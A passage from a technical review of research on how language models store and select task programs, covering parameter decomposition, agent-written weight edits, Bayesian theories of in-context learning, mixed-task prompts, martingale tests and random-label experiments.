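To test whether the decomposition was faithful, Bushnaq and colleagues removed subcomponents and measured the model's loss in predicting text (lower is better). The loss was 2.71 for the original model and 2.72 with all the subcomponents on. With only those of nonzero importance on, the model was noticeably weaker, with a loss of 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

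The adversary caused far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the divergence from the original model was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. So some subcomponents that the method marks as unimportant can together ruin the output. They don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can exploit random interference from idle circuits, but they suspect that much greater robustness is possible.

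One behaviour they traced is the prediction of "her" after "The princess lost", which the model makes with probability 0.586. Subcomponents in the first layer read "princess" and write a signal associated with women, among other things. Attention in the last layer carries this signal to the position of "lost". When they removed the subcomponent that writes the signal at that position, the model's top prediction changed to "his". Another pathway responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. On their own, six subcomponents, nearly all from these two pathways, predict "her" with probability 0.895.

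With these six subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when the adversary could partly switch on the others, so they don't seem to be the whole program for "her". With a set of 150, the probability was 0.443 under the same test. The corresponding set for "The prince lost his" had 160 subcomponents, and 95 of them also appeared in the "princess" set at the same positions. The model therefore seems to run a largely shared computation in which gender makes a small difference, rather than a separate program for each pronoun. Some parts are more general still. A subcomponent that helps the last layer attend to the previous word in the princess sentence does the same when the model closes the bracket in "< u , v >".

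Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its output so that the model would predict an "o", completing a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects when trained on 947 examples. With ten examples, LoRA did better than the hand edit on text near the emoticons but worse on text in general. The researchers had picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so the result is weak evidence of how often such clean edits are possible.

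### Decomposing only what a task uses

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduced the computation needed by decomposing only the parts of a model that process chosen inputs. The rest of each matrix stays in one catch-all component. On the chosen inputs, an adversary removes some or all of the catch-all, so the subcomponents have to produce the output without relying on it. On general text, the catch-all stays on, and a penalty discourages the subcomponents from being active. Without the general text, training would leave the subcomponents arbitrary in directions that the chosen inputs don't use, and removing a subcomponent could have unpredictable effects elsewhere.

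They first applied this to the same four-layer model, searching for all the subcomponents that process CSS, the language that styles web pages. They found 1,638, using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. A model containing only these stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but diverged by 2 or more on every other language they tried. On English text, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

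One set of subcomponents was roughly sufficient for predicting CSS, but removing the whole set could not delete CSS alone, because many of its subcomponents also process other text. Removing individual subcomponents that were rarely active elsewhere did worsen CSS predictions while leaving predictions for other languages unchanged. One of these subcomponents was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

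Two memorised lines of Python separated more cleanly. A 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings had learned the common lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 subcomponents, some specific to one line and others active on both. Removing the subcomponents specific to one line erased its ending with almost no effect on other text. They then took one subcomponent specific to each line and swapped the outputs of the two, leaving the inputs each responds to unchanged. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and most of its other predictions hardly changed.

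The method's training does not reward such swaps, so their success is better evidence of real connections in the model than successful removal would be. But the experiment used an easy case, with two short memorised sequences, and included swaps of only two pairs of subcomponents.

### Writing programs into the weights

Researchers can also study how models store programs by adding programs to them. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave AI agents 16 examples of a task and access to the weights of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The six tasks were finding antonyms, naming capitals, forming past tenses, translating words into French, doubling numbers and adding 7. An agent could change any weight and run the small model up to 50 times, but could not use gradient-based training. The goal was for the edited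 model to do the task without examples, from a prompt containing only "Input:" and a query on one line and "Output:" on the next.

The unedited model scored at most about 3% on any task in this format. The table compares average scores across the tasks for three methods: the agents' edits, putting 16 examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on the same examples.

| Method | Accuracy, finished runs | Accuracy, all runs | Median parameters changed |
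|---|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% | 89.3% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 8,512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.5% | 4.4 million |
| Gemini 4 Argon (longer runs) | 93.0% | 87.6% | 374,080 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 92.6% | 545,664 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 87.9% | 87.9% | 22 million |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 86.5% | 86.5% | 494 million |

The agents had an advantage because they could draw on prior knowledge of the tasks, and in about half the runs they wrote extra examples. When Skianis and Likas limited the agents to the 16 examples, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra 81.0%, while the four fine-tuning methods averaged between 86.5% and 88.2%. The edits also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When "Q:" and "A:" replaced "Input:" and "Output:", the accuracy of Claude Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%, while accuracy with examples in the prompt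 was still 89%.

In most runs, the agents measured how the examples shifted the model's activations just before the answer, then wrote this shift into the weights. The shift is a task vector, an activation pattern that can induce the task in a prompt without examples. The simplest edits changed a few units in a feed-forward block, giving each a key *k* that responds to the prompt format and a value *v* that supplies the task. For an incoming activation *x*, such a unit adds *v* to the residual stream when *k* · *x* is about 1, and almost nothing, roughly (*k* · *x*)²*v*, when *k* · *x* is close to 0.

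A unit of this kind consists of three vectors of 896 numbers, which Skianis and Likas consider too small to hold a lookup table. If a small edit makes the model name capitals that were not among the examples, the capitals must come from weights that the edit did not change. The edit then permanently switches on an ability the model already had, which is good evidence that the behaviour for this task is stored in the weights.

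A scripted version of the same unit scored about 90% on capitals but 0% on adding 7. In another condition, Gemini 4 Argon received a description of the addition task and a list of inputs without answers, and built a circuit that worked digit by digit. The circuit was always correct on new numbers, but it required changing 9.7 million weights and ruined the model's predictions on ordinary text.

### Two programs behind one format

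Skianis and Likas tested whether one model could hold two of these programs by having agents add a second task to a model that already carried an edit for a first task. Queries for both tasks had the same format, so only the input word showed which task a query belonged to. The agents didn't know about the earlier edit.

In one run, Gemini 4 Argon had already written an antonym program that scored 90.5%. To add capitals, it replaced the codes for "Input" and "Output" with those for "Country" and "Capital". The model then processed every query as a question about a country's capital, including requests for antonyms. Accuracy was 96.5% on capitals and 0% on antonyms. Every weight of the antonym program was unchanged, but nothing in the query could make the model use it properly.

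This happened because the programs depended more on the format than on the task. Across 23 working key-and-value edits, the median activation of the largest unit was 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks and zero on ordinary text. Only four of these units responded at least twice as strongly to their own task as to the others.

When Skianis and Likas told Gemini 4 Argon about the first task and gave it the original examples, it found the earlier edit and repaired the conflict. It rewrote the keys of 12 of the 13 antonym units so that countries no longer activated those units, left all the values unchanged, and put the capitals program in unused units. The model then scored 90.0% on antonyms and 86.0% on capitals. In this case, keeping the programs separate depended mainly on when each one switched on. The unedited model could already do this with 32 mixed, unlabelled examples of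 both tasks in its prompt, scoring about 94% on each.

These results come from one run per combination of method and tasks. The simple units are also less typical of edits to larger models. On models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Gemini 4 Argon's edits changed between 29,000 and 7 billion parameters. The largest edit changed perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by less than one point, while an unfinished edit of 6.1 million parameters raised it from 4.8 to over 10,000.

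### From subcomponents to programs

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights. Any matrix can be written as a sum in countless ways, so the fact that the pieces add up proves little. Because networks are nonlinear, adding the weights of two programs also doesn't simply add their behaviour. When Skianis and Likas added pairs of edits that each worked alone, accuracy on one of the two tasks fell below 8% in nine of eleven cases. Ordinary training may avoid such interference, since it adjusts all of a model's abilities together. The removal tests in VPD partly check whether it does, because they require that turning unused subcomponents on or off makes no difference. The adversary's success shows that this requirement is met only approximately.

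If a model has two mechanisms for the same task, a decomposition may also reproduce the output with one and miss the other. Vigouroux and Sharkey think their targeted method may be especially prone to this, because the catch-all component can absorb the second mechanism.

A subcomponent is also much smaller than the programs that the selection account needs. It belongs to one matrix, reads one direction and writes one direction, whereas naming a capital takes several steps across layers and token positions. Bushnaq and colleagues' procedure for grouping subcomponents into larger components only groups those that matter at the same position, so it can miss a program that finds information at one word and uses it at another. Their diagrams of the princess sentence show how strongly one subcomponent influences the next, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could run the computation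 from them alone.

The decomposed models are also small. The largest has 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, which makes it about the size of GPT-2 Small and roughly 2,000 times smaller than GPT-3. Researchers have mostly traced how these models predict ordinary text and code, such as pronouns, brackets and import statements, not how they perform tasks set by worked examples in a prompt.

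## Inferring the task: the Bayesian account and prompts that mix tasks

A model that has a program for naming capitals must still infer from the prompt that a capital should come next. Xie and colleagues explain this step as Bayesian inference. The model starts with a probability for every task it might face, and each example raises the probability of the tasks that make that example likely. Their theory also explains how training on ordinary documents, few of which are lists of worked examples, could produce a model that infers tasks this way.

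### From documents to prompts

Most documents keep to one subject and one format. In a short biography, a nationality and then an occupation often follow the name, so a model can predict the next word better once it has recognised the text as a biography. Xie and colleagues call whatever stays fixed throughout a document its concept. The training data doesn't label the concept, so the model has to infer it from the words so far.

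In the mathematical version, each concept *θ* sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random through hidden states and emits a token from each. Each document comes from a single concept. A prompt consists of *n* independent examples that share a concept *θ*\*, separated by a delimiter such as a line break, and then a new input. One such prompt gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and ends with "Marie Curie was". Each line could come from a biography, but a biography is unlikely to move straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The joins between examples are therefore misleading evidence, and for the theory to hold, they must not outweigh the evidence inside the examples.

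The model's prediction is the weighted sum given earlier, with concepts in place of tasks. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a rival concept *θ* relative to that of the right one is

(*p*(*θ*) / *p*(*θ*\*)) · exp(*n* · *r*_n(*θ*)).

The first factor is the ratio of the two concepts' probabilities before the prompt. In the second, *r*_n(*θ*) is the log of the ratio of the prompt's probability under *θ* to its probability under *θ*\*, divided by the number of examples. If this average converges to a negative number, the weight of the rival concept *θ* shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. Xie and colleagues describe this as the model "selecting" the prompt concept.

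This can happen within two examples. Suppose only two tasks are possible, the target has a prior probability of 0.1, and each example is 16 times as likely under the target as under the other task. The odds on the target start at 1 to 9. The first example raises them to 16 to 9, a probability of 0.64, and the second raises them to 256 to 9, a probability of about 0.97.

The same arithmetic shows how a few examples could pick one program from a large library. With a million equally likely tasks, and examples 16 times likelier under the target than under any other task, the target's probability is about 0.51 after five examples and 0.94 after six. Real examples are often less informative, because several tasks can fit the same example. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the opening "Albert Einstein was", which could continue with "physicist", "German" or "wise". An example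 that ends in "physicist" makes nationality an unlikely task, but it doesn't distinguish "name the person's occupation" from "name what the person is famous for".

### What the theorem assumes

The main theorem states that, as the number of examples grows, the model's most likely answer becomes the one that is most likely under the right concept. This requires the right concept to be distinguishable from every other. For an example of *k* tokens, the condition is

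Σ_j KL_j(*θ*\* ‖ *θ*) > *ε*_start + *ε*_delim,

where KL_j measures how far the two concepts' predictions for token *j* diverge, and the two error terms bound the misleading evidence from the start of an example and from the delimiter. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet, because they add evidence without adding joins. The sum covers every token in the example, so the inputs count as evidence too, and a column of country names already narrows down the task before any answer appears.

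Some concepts may be too similar to meet this condition. Xie and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that the extra error this causes still falls roughly in proportion to 1/*k*. Confusing such concepts adds little error because they make similar predictions.

The theorem also assumes that the model reproduces the distribution of its training text exactly, so it describes what a perfect next-token predictor would do, whatever its internal workings. It is a poor argument for the storage claim because it assumes that *θ*\* is one of the concepts behind the training documents, and therefore that the task was available before the prompt. It does show that, if the task was available, a predictor with no special training in learning from examples could still find it.

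### An artificial language with five concepts

To test the theory on real networks, Xie and colleagues generated a training set called GINC from five concepts, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens in total. They trained transformers on it, as well as LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and has no attention heads. The prompts contained up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. As the theory predicted, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples.

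Xie and colleagues then changed the training data to find out what this ability depended on. Networks trained on a single concept gained nothing from the examples, and neither did networks trained on random transitions, even though these included every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. In-context learning also failed when a network trained on the usual five concepts received prompts from five new ones. The selection account predicts this failure, but training on only five concepts does little to encourage a general learning procedure. They also suggest that a model might handle some new concepts if it represents syntax and meaning separately, because it could then combine a familiar syntax with a familiar meaning that it has never seen together. This is a form of the composition account.

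The theory does not account for all the results. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers predicted held-out text equally well, with a loss of 1.33, but the 16-layer one was more accurate in context, at 85% against 81%. A small LSTM reached 96%. The theory treats the model as a perfect predictor, so it cannot explain why networks with the same loss differ in accuracy. Accuracy also varied by 10 to 40 percentage points when Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the same four examples.

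### Prompts that mix tasks

Each GINC prompt illustrates one concept, but Xiong and colleagues gave models prompts that mixed examples of several tasks in random order and ended with a query that fitted all of them. In one of their four sets of tasks, the answer was the sum of two numbers, written in digits, English, French or Spanish. In another, it was a country's capital, its continent or its name in capital letters. In a third, the query was two numbers joined by "@", and the answer was the first number, the second or their sum. With 20 examples of each task in the prompt, they measured the probability that three models, from the GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Qwen-1.5 families, gave to each correct answer.

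The models often gave substantial probability to more than one answer. For one prompt with equal numbers of examples from the four addition tasks, the model gave the four tasks' answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22. Almost all the probability went to correct answers, but one task's answer received about half of it.

The tendency to blend tasks doesn't depend on having seen mixed lists in pretraining text. Xiong and colleagues tested this by training a small GPT-2 from scratch on prompts that each contained a single task. On mixed prompts, the model still spread its probability over the tasks, roughly in proportion to each task's share of the examples.

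They also looked for the blend inside Llama-3 8B, using task vectors, which they obtained by averaging an activation over many prompts. The vector from a mixed prompt lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, and its position depended on the mixture. An experimenter can also make a blend directly. For two tasks with vectors *V*₁ and *V*₂, Xiong and colleagues inserted

*λV*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*V*₂

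into a run on a query without examples, and varied *λ* between 0 and 1. The model again gave probability to both answers. But it gave more probability to irrelevant outputs than it did with a mixed prompt, and the two answers' shares followed *λ* less closely. When the tasks were writing numbers in German and in Italian, irrelevant outputs took a large share of the total, though the two correct answers usually remained the most likely ones. A blended task vector can thus produce task superposition, but it reproduces only part of what a mixed prompt does.

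*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) provides related evidence about function vectors, a kind of task vector built from the outputs of attention heads. It splits the vector for a whole prompt into one part per example, then tests whether a weighted sum of the parts can rebuild it, using the same weights for a whole batch of prompts. The sums came much closer to the true vectors than control sums that matched examples with the wrong prompts. This fits the idea that each example contributes separately to the signal, although the controls also partly recovered the vectors, presumably because all examples of a task are similar.

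### What a reasoner who expects one task would do

A Bayesian reasoner who assumes that each prompt contains a single task should not give proportional answers. Suppose two tasks have equal priors, and each example is 16 times more likely under its own task than under the other. A prompt with twelve examples of task A and eight of task B has a surplus of four for A, so the odds on A are 16⁴, or 65,536 to 1. The reasoner should therefore give almost no probability to B's answer, whereas a model that matches proportions would give it 40%.

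Ten examples of each task are less informative, because they cancel out and leave the odds at 1 to 1. But a small difference in how strongly the examples favour their own task can break the tie. If each A example favours A by 20 to 1 and each B example favours B by 16 to 1, then 20 of each leave odds of 87 to 1 for A. A reasoner who expects one task should therefore be nearly certain on most real prompts, even balanced ones, and should rarely divide its probability as evenly as in the addition example above.

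Bayesian inference does lead to proportional answers if the task is drawn separately for each example and all possible shares of A and B are equally likely beforehand. After twelve examples of A and eight of B, the probability that the next one is A is then 13/22, or 0.59. Topic models make a similar assumption about documents, in which each word can come from a different topic. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes work by Wang and colleagues that treats in-context learning as a form of topic modelling. Proportional output is thus compatible with Bayesian inference, but it fits a separate choice of task for each example better than a single choice for the whole prompt.

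The small GPT-2 is a harder case because everything in its training supported the assumption of one task per prompt. But if the tasks are exact, a mixed prompt has zero probability under every task, so Bayes' rule gives no answer. The network extrapolates on such a prompt, and seems to do so by averaging over the examples.

Xiong and colleagues construct a transformer by hand that works this way. For each example, it runs all the tasks and compares their outputs with the given label. A task scores 1 if its output matches and 0 if it doesn't. The network averages these scores over the prompt and uses the averages to weight the tasks' answers to the query. The construction proves that a transformer can produce task superposition, but it runs the tasks in separate attention heads, so the tasks' programs need not overlap.

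The query can also affect which examples influence a model's output. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) tested prompts containing examples of two simple tasks and of their combination, with a query that always required the combination. Models sometimes matched the query to the examples of a simple task and did only that task. They matched largely on the operator symbols in the examples, and less on the meaning of the content. Xiong and colleagues used queries that fitted every task in the prompt, so a model could not use the query to favour one task's examples. When the query is more similar to one group of examples, a model that weights examples by similarity can appear to have selected a single task without having settled on one for the whole prompt.

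### How closely the outputs match the mixture

Xiong and colleagues report that larger models solve more tasks at once and are better calibrated: their probabilities are closer to the proportions of the tasks in the prompt. They tested Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using prompts of 60 examples that mixed six tasks on two-digit numbers: repeating the number, negating it, adding one, subtracting one, doubling and squaring. In the larger models, more of the six correct answers were among the six most likely outputs. This is a fairly weak test of blending, because an answer with a probability of 1% can still be among the top six.

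They measured calibration by the KL divergence KL(*P*‖*D*), where *P* is the model's output and *D* is the mixture in the prompt. A critic of the paper has pointed out that the lowest value reported for an even mixture was around 1.5, and that distributions with this divergence are far from even. But the critic calculated KL(*D*‖*P*), which can differ considerably from KL(*P*‖*D*). This table gives both, in natural logarithms, for two of the critic's distributions and for the addition prompt above.

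| Probabilities of the tasks' answers | KL(*P*‖*D*), the paper's definition | KL(*D*‖*P*), the critic's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.13, 0.11, 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 for one task, 0.02 for each of five others | 1.31 | 1.49 |
| 0.33 for each of three tasks, 0.004 for each of three others | 0.63 | 1.52 |

For the second row, the paper's value is 0.9 · ln(0.9 · 6) + 5 · 0.02 · ln(0.02 · 6) = 1.31. The critic's value is (1/6) · ln(1/(6 · 0.9)) + (5/6) · ln(1/(6 · 0.02)) = 1.49.

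Using the paper's definition makes the criticism stronger. With six equally common tasks, KL(*P*‖*D*) has a maximum of ln 6, or 1.79, when all the probability goes to one task. A value of 1.5 would mean, for instance, about 95% for one task and 1% for each of the others. On these six tasks, even the best-calibrated model was therefore closer to choosing one task than to matching the mix of tasks in the prompt. The abstract of the July 2025 version still states that larger models "better calibrate their output distribution". This can be true relative to smaller models, but it doesn't mean that the larger models are well calibrated.

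Per-example blending fits the results from the addition prompt and the small GPT-2 well, but it fits the number tasks less well. The model's concentration on one of the number tasks doesn't establish strict selection either. With an equal number of examples for each task, it could reflect the model's prior preference for an easy or common task.

The same critic also objected to what Xiong and colleagues call "generation collapse". After the first token of an answer, they write, a model tends to continue with a single task. The critic imagined a model that answers one query after another, with each answer added to the prompt. If it is calibrated, it behaves like a Pólya urn, from which one draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Starting from *a* examples of task A and *b* of task B, the share of A in the long run follows a distribution with density proportional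 to

*x*^(*a*−1) (1 − *x*)^(*b*−1).

For ten examples of each, this has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. A calibrated model would therefore stay near the original mixture and not drift to one task.

The mathematics is right, but it seems to address a different claim from the one Xiong and colleagues make. They discuss collapse as a problem for decoding, and they see promise in a method by Shen and colleagues that generates several streams of text from one pass through the model. This suggests that they mean collapse across the tokens within one answer. Collapse of that kind doesn't indicate poor calibration. If an answer to an addition query begins with "cent", a calibrated model should continue in French, because the first token has settled the language.

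### The martingale test

The urn has a property that makes a more general test of Bayesian behaviour possible. With six A balls and four B balls, the chance of drawing A is 0.6. After the draw, the chance is 7/11 if the ball was A and 6/11 if it was B, and the average of these is 0.6 · 7/11 + 0.4 · 6/11 = 0.6. A draw from the urn itself does not change the expected chance of A. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, call this the martingale property and express it as

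*p*(*Z*_{n+1} = *z* | *Z*_1, …, *Z*_n) = *p*(*Z*_{n+k} = *z* | *Z*_1, …, *Z*_n).

If a Bayesian reasoner treats observations as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, then given the first *n* observations it must make the same prediction for the next one as for any later one. A language model breaks this rule if its predictions drift in a consistent direction as it generates further data itself, because it has then treated its own output as new evidence. Falck and colleagues call such drift "introspective hallucination".

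They tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data. In the coin-flip experiment, a model saw 50 flips of a coin that came up heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and then generated more. Most models stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference model over 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more common over 100 flips. With numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated in the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

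Another test measured how fast uncertainty falls as the number of observations, *n*, grows. A Bayesian model's uncertainty about the coin, measured as a squared error, should fall in proportion to 1/*n*. In Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it fell more slowly, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to this rate. Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

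The long runs are weaker evidence for this than the short ones. As Falck and colleagues acknowledge, a model that has a small chance of going wrong at each step will probably do so eventually. With a 1% chance per step, the probability is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They tried to limit this problem by keeping runs short in most tests and removing outliers, so it is unlikely to explain all the failures. They also suggest that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the larger GPT-3 on coin flips.

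Much of the original theory is also compatible with failing the martingale test. In Xie and colleagues' model, a document is a sequence, and the hidden state at the end of one example affects the start of the next. Even a perfect Bayesian predictor of such documents would be sensitive to order, so it could fail the test. The failures are evidence against the stronger idea that a model treats the examples in a prompt as an unordered sample. The worked posterior above relies on that assumption, because it multiplies the odds by 16 each time, whatever the order.

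### Replies to the martingale objection

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, also used biased coins but looked at how models change their predictions as flips accumulate. The models often started with a poor prior, such as an unwarranted expectation of heads, but their updates broadly followed Bayes' rule. Most of the remaining error came from the prior. Flips in the prompt also influenced the models more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias. These results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues, because a model can respond well to data it is given and still drift when it generates its own.

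Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction for unordered data. They ask instead how much these effects cost. If a Bayesian predictor sets the standard, a model's expected extra loss at each step is the KL divergence between the two predictions, and the total loss is the sum over all steps. They also prove that the average loss for a single order of the examples has two parts:

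loss for one order = loss after averaging predictions over orders + cost of using only one order.

The second part is never negative and is zero only if order makes no difference. It measures the amount of order sensitivity, whereas the martingale test gives a pass or a fail.

For two Qwen2.5 models, the extra loss was small on simple data. After 256 binary observations, it was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter one. With four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022, respectively. These figures include the effect of a safeguard that mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the model's predictions. By themselves, they are weak evidence for Bayesian inference, because after 256 observations almost any sensible method predicts roughly the observed frequencies.

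Small samples better distinguish Bayesian prediction from prediction based on observed frequencies. After a single coin toss lands heads, a predictor that uses observed frequencies gives tails a probability of zero, whereas a Bayesian one gives it some probability. Chlon and colleagues found that the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, most clearly when there were few observations. This difference in fit disappeared as the two methods' predictions converged.

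Other work tries to make models more coherent. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a method that removes the effect of example order by shuffling the examples when the model is in use, which takes more computation but no further training. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the martingale test and reports a procedure that stabilises a model's beliefs as it repeatedly generates data from its own predictions. The paper notes that this departs from standard use, so the result shows that models can become coherent under special conditions. It does not show that an ordinary prompt makes them coherent. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), however, states that transformers can learn to be Bayesian predictors in suitable training environments but finds no consistent evidence that language models make coherent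 predictions in practice.

### Bayesian predictions without a library of programs

Suppose a future model passed every one of these tests. It would still be possible that it had no stored programs to choose from. After *k* heads in *n* flips, a Bayesian who starts with all biases equally likely predicts heads with probability

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

A network can compute this formula by counting, adding one and dividing, without a separate program for each possible bias or any representation of the bias. The formula follows from the prior in Falck and colleagues' Bayesian reference model, but for binary data it is also the "add-one" rule that Chlon and colleagues include among their non-Bayesian baselines. We therefore cannot tell from predictions alone which description fits the mechanism.

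De Finetti's theorem, which Falck and colleagues use to justify their test, implies that under mild conditions any predictor that treats data as exchangeable behaves as if it were inferring a hidden variable. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this variable corresponds to anything in the network, or that it takes a limited number of separate values, as a choice among stored programs would require.

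A Bayesian account can also include learning. Lin and Lee, in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, use one probabilistic model for both task retrieval, in which examples activate a skill from pretraining, and task learning, in which examples teach a new one. They use it to offer a possible explanation for why a model's error can first rise with more examples and then fall. A few examples may retrieve the wrong skill, and the model then learns the right one from further examples.

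A simple calculation shows how one rule can do both. Suppose the task is to multiply a number by a fixed slope, and the slopes in training clustered around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The prompt uses a slope of 1.5, and each example gives a noisy estimate of it with a standard deviation of 1. If the estimates average 1.5, the Bayesian estimate after *n* examples is

(25 · 1 + *n* · 1.5) / (25 + *n*),

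where 25 is 1/0.2², the weight of the prior. After five examples the estimate is 1.08, close to the familiar task. After 100 it is 1.40, and most of the way to a slope that was very rare in training. If every slope in training had been exactly 1, the estimate would have stayed at 1 however many examples followed.

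## Tests that change the labels or format of the examples

An ordinary prompt cannot show whether a model selects a stored program or learns a rule from the examples, because both lead to the same answer. Researchers have therefore altered the examples, for instance by giving them wrong labels. Wrong labels should lower accuracy a lot if the model learns the mapping from the pairs of texts and labels, but only a little if the examples just identify a task the model already knows, since the texts and the label words are enough to identify it.

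The table uses a prompt with 16 labelled film reviews followed by an unlabelled one, "a warm and funny film". It shows four ways to label two of the 16 reviews, and the answer each account predicts for the unlabelled review.

| Labels | "a joy throughout" | "two hours of boredom" | Selection | Learning | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | positive | positive | positive |
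| Random | either | either | positive | either, at even odds | positive |
| Flipped | negative | positive | positive | negative | negative |
| Meaningless | foo | bar | foo or bar, at even odds | foo | foo |

On the composition account, the model can classify the review's sentiment and then apply a second step, such as "give the opposite" or "replace positive with foo". With random labels, no second step fits the examples, so the model would probably just give the sentiment. Changing the labels can therefore distinguish selection from the rival accounts, but does little to distinguish those accounts from each other.

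### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested random labels on six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They count 12 models because they used each one in two ways. The direct method predicts the label from the text, while the channel method scores how probable the text is given each label. The prompts had 16 examples and came from 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but the two largest models were tested on only six of these. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) kept 97% of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice questions, though it lost nearly 10 points on classification.

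Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the input texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but had almost no effect with the channel method, in which the model never has to produce a label. Random words were still better than no labels. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) reports a similar result for detecting illicit promotion, where a Mistral model did worse with 32 unlabelled examples than with no examples.

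The random-label result became the main behavioural evidence for selection, but part of it can be explained by low baseline accuracy. With the direct method, several of the models hardly beat guessing on many datasets even when the labels were correct, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, add that Min and colleagues tested only one model above 20 billion parameters, fixed the number of examples at 16 in their main tests, and did not measure confidence.

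A model's accuracy can stay the same even when its confidence falls sharply, for example from a probability of 0.95 for the right label after correctly labelled examples to 0.55 after randomly labelled ones. Kossen and colleagues therefore measured the log likelihood of the right label in LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, using as many examples as fitted in the prompt. For LLaMA-2-70B, random labels lowered this log likelihood on all nine tasks, by 0.51 on film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) and by 0.80 on news topics. If these are natural logarithms, a fall of 0.51 multiplies the typical probability of the right label by 0.6.

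This refutes the claim that models ignore how inputs are paired with labels. It is weaker evidence that they learn from the pairing, because contradictory labels also make the ordinary sentiment task fit the prompt less well. The predictions of a Bayesian model that only selects among stored behaviours should therefore also become less certain.

Correct labels seem to matter less when the model recognises the task. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, looked for signs of recognition inside eight models with up to 40 billion parameters. They gave a model country-capital pairs and translated its internal state at the label "Berlin" into words, layer by layer. At layer 17 the top-ranked word was "capital". When they replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", "capital" disappeared from the top ranks. On tasks the models recognised in this sense, one example worked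 almost as well as many, and random labels did little harm as long as no example resembled the query. On tasks they did not recognise, such as sorting questions by type, the models copied the label of a similar example, so they answered correctly only if that label was correct.

The choice of datasets biases these experiments towards recognition. Film-review sentiment is a standard test, and many models classify reviews well without any examples. If random labels reduce accuracy only slightly on such a task, that is weak evidence of what a model would do with an unfamiliar one.

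### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed that models do both things, and set out to measure them separately. They call it task recognition when a model uses the inputs and the labels but not the way they are paired:

*p*(*y* | *x*, {(*x*_i, *y*_i)}) = *p*(*y* | *x*, {*x*_i}, {*y*_i}).

Task learning is the ability to pick up a new mapping from the input-label pairs. With random labels, a model can rely only on task recognition. To isolate learning, Pan and colleagues removed the wording that described the task and used numbers, letters or symbols as labels. They randomly reassigned these labels to the classes for each prompt, because models tended to associate even "0" with "negative".

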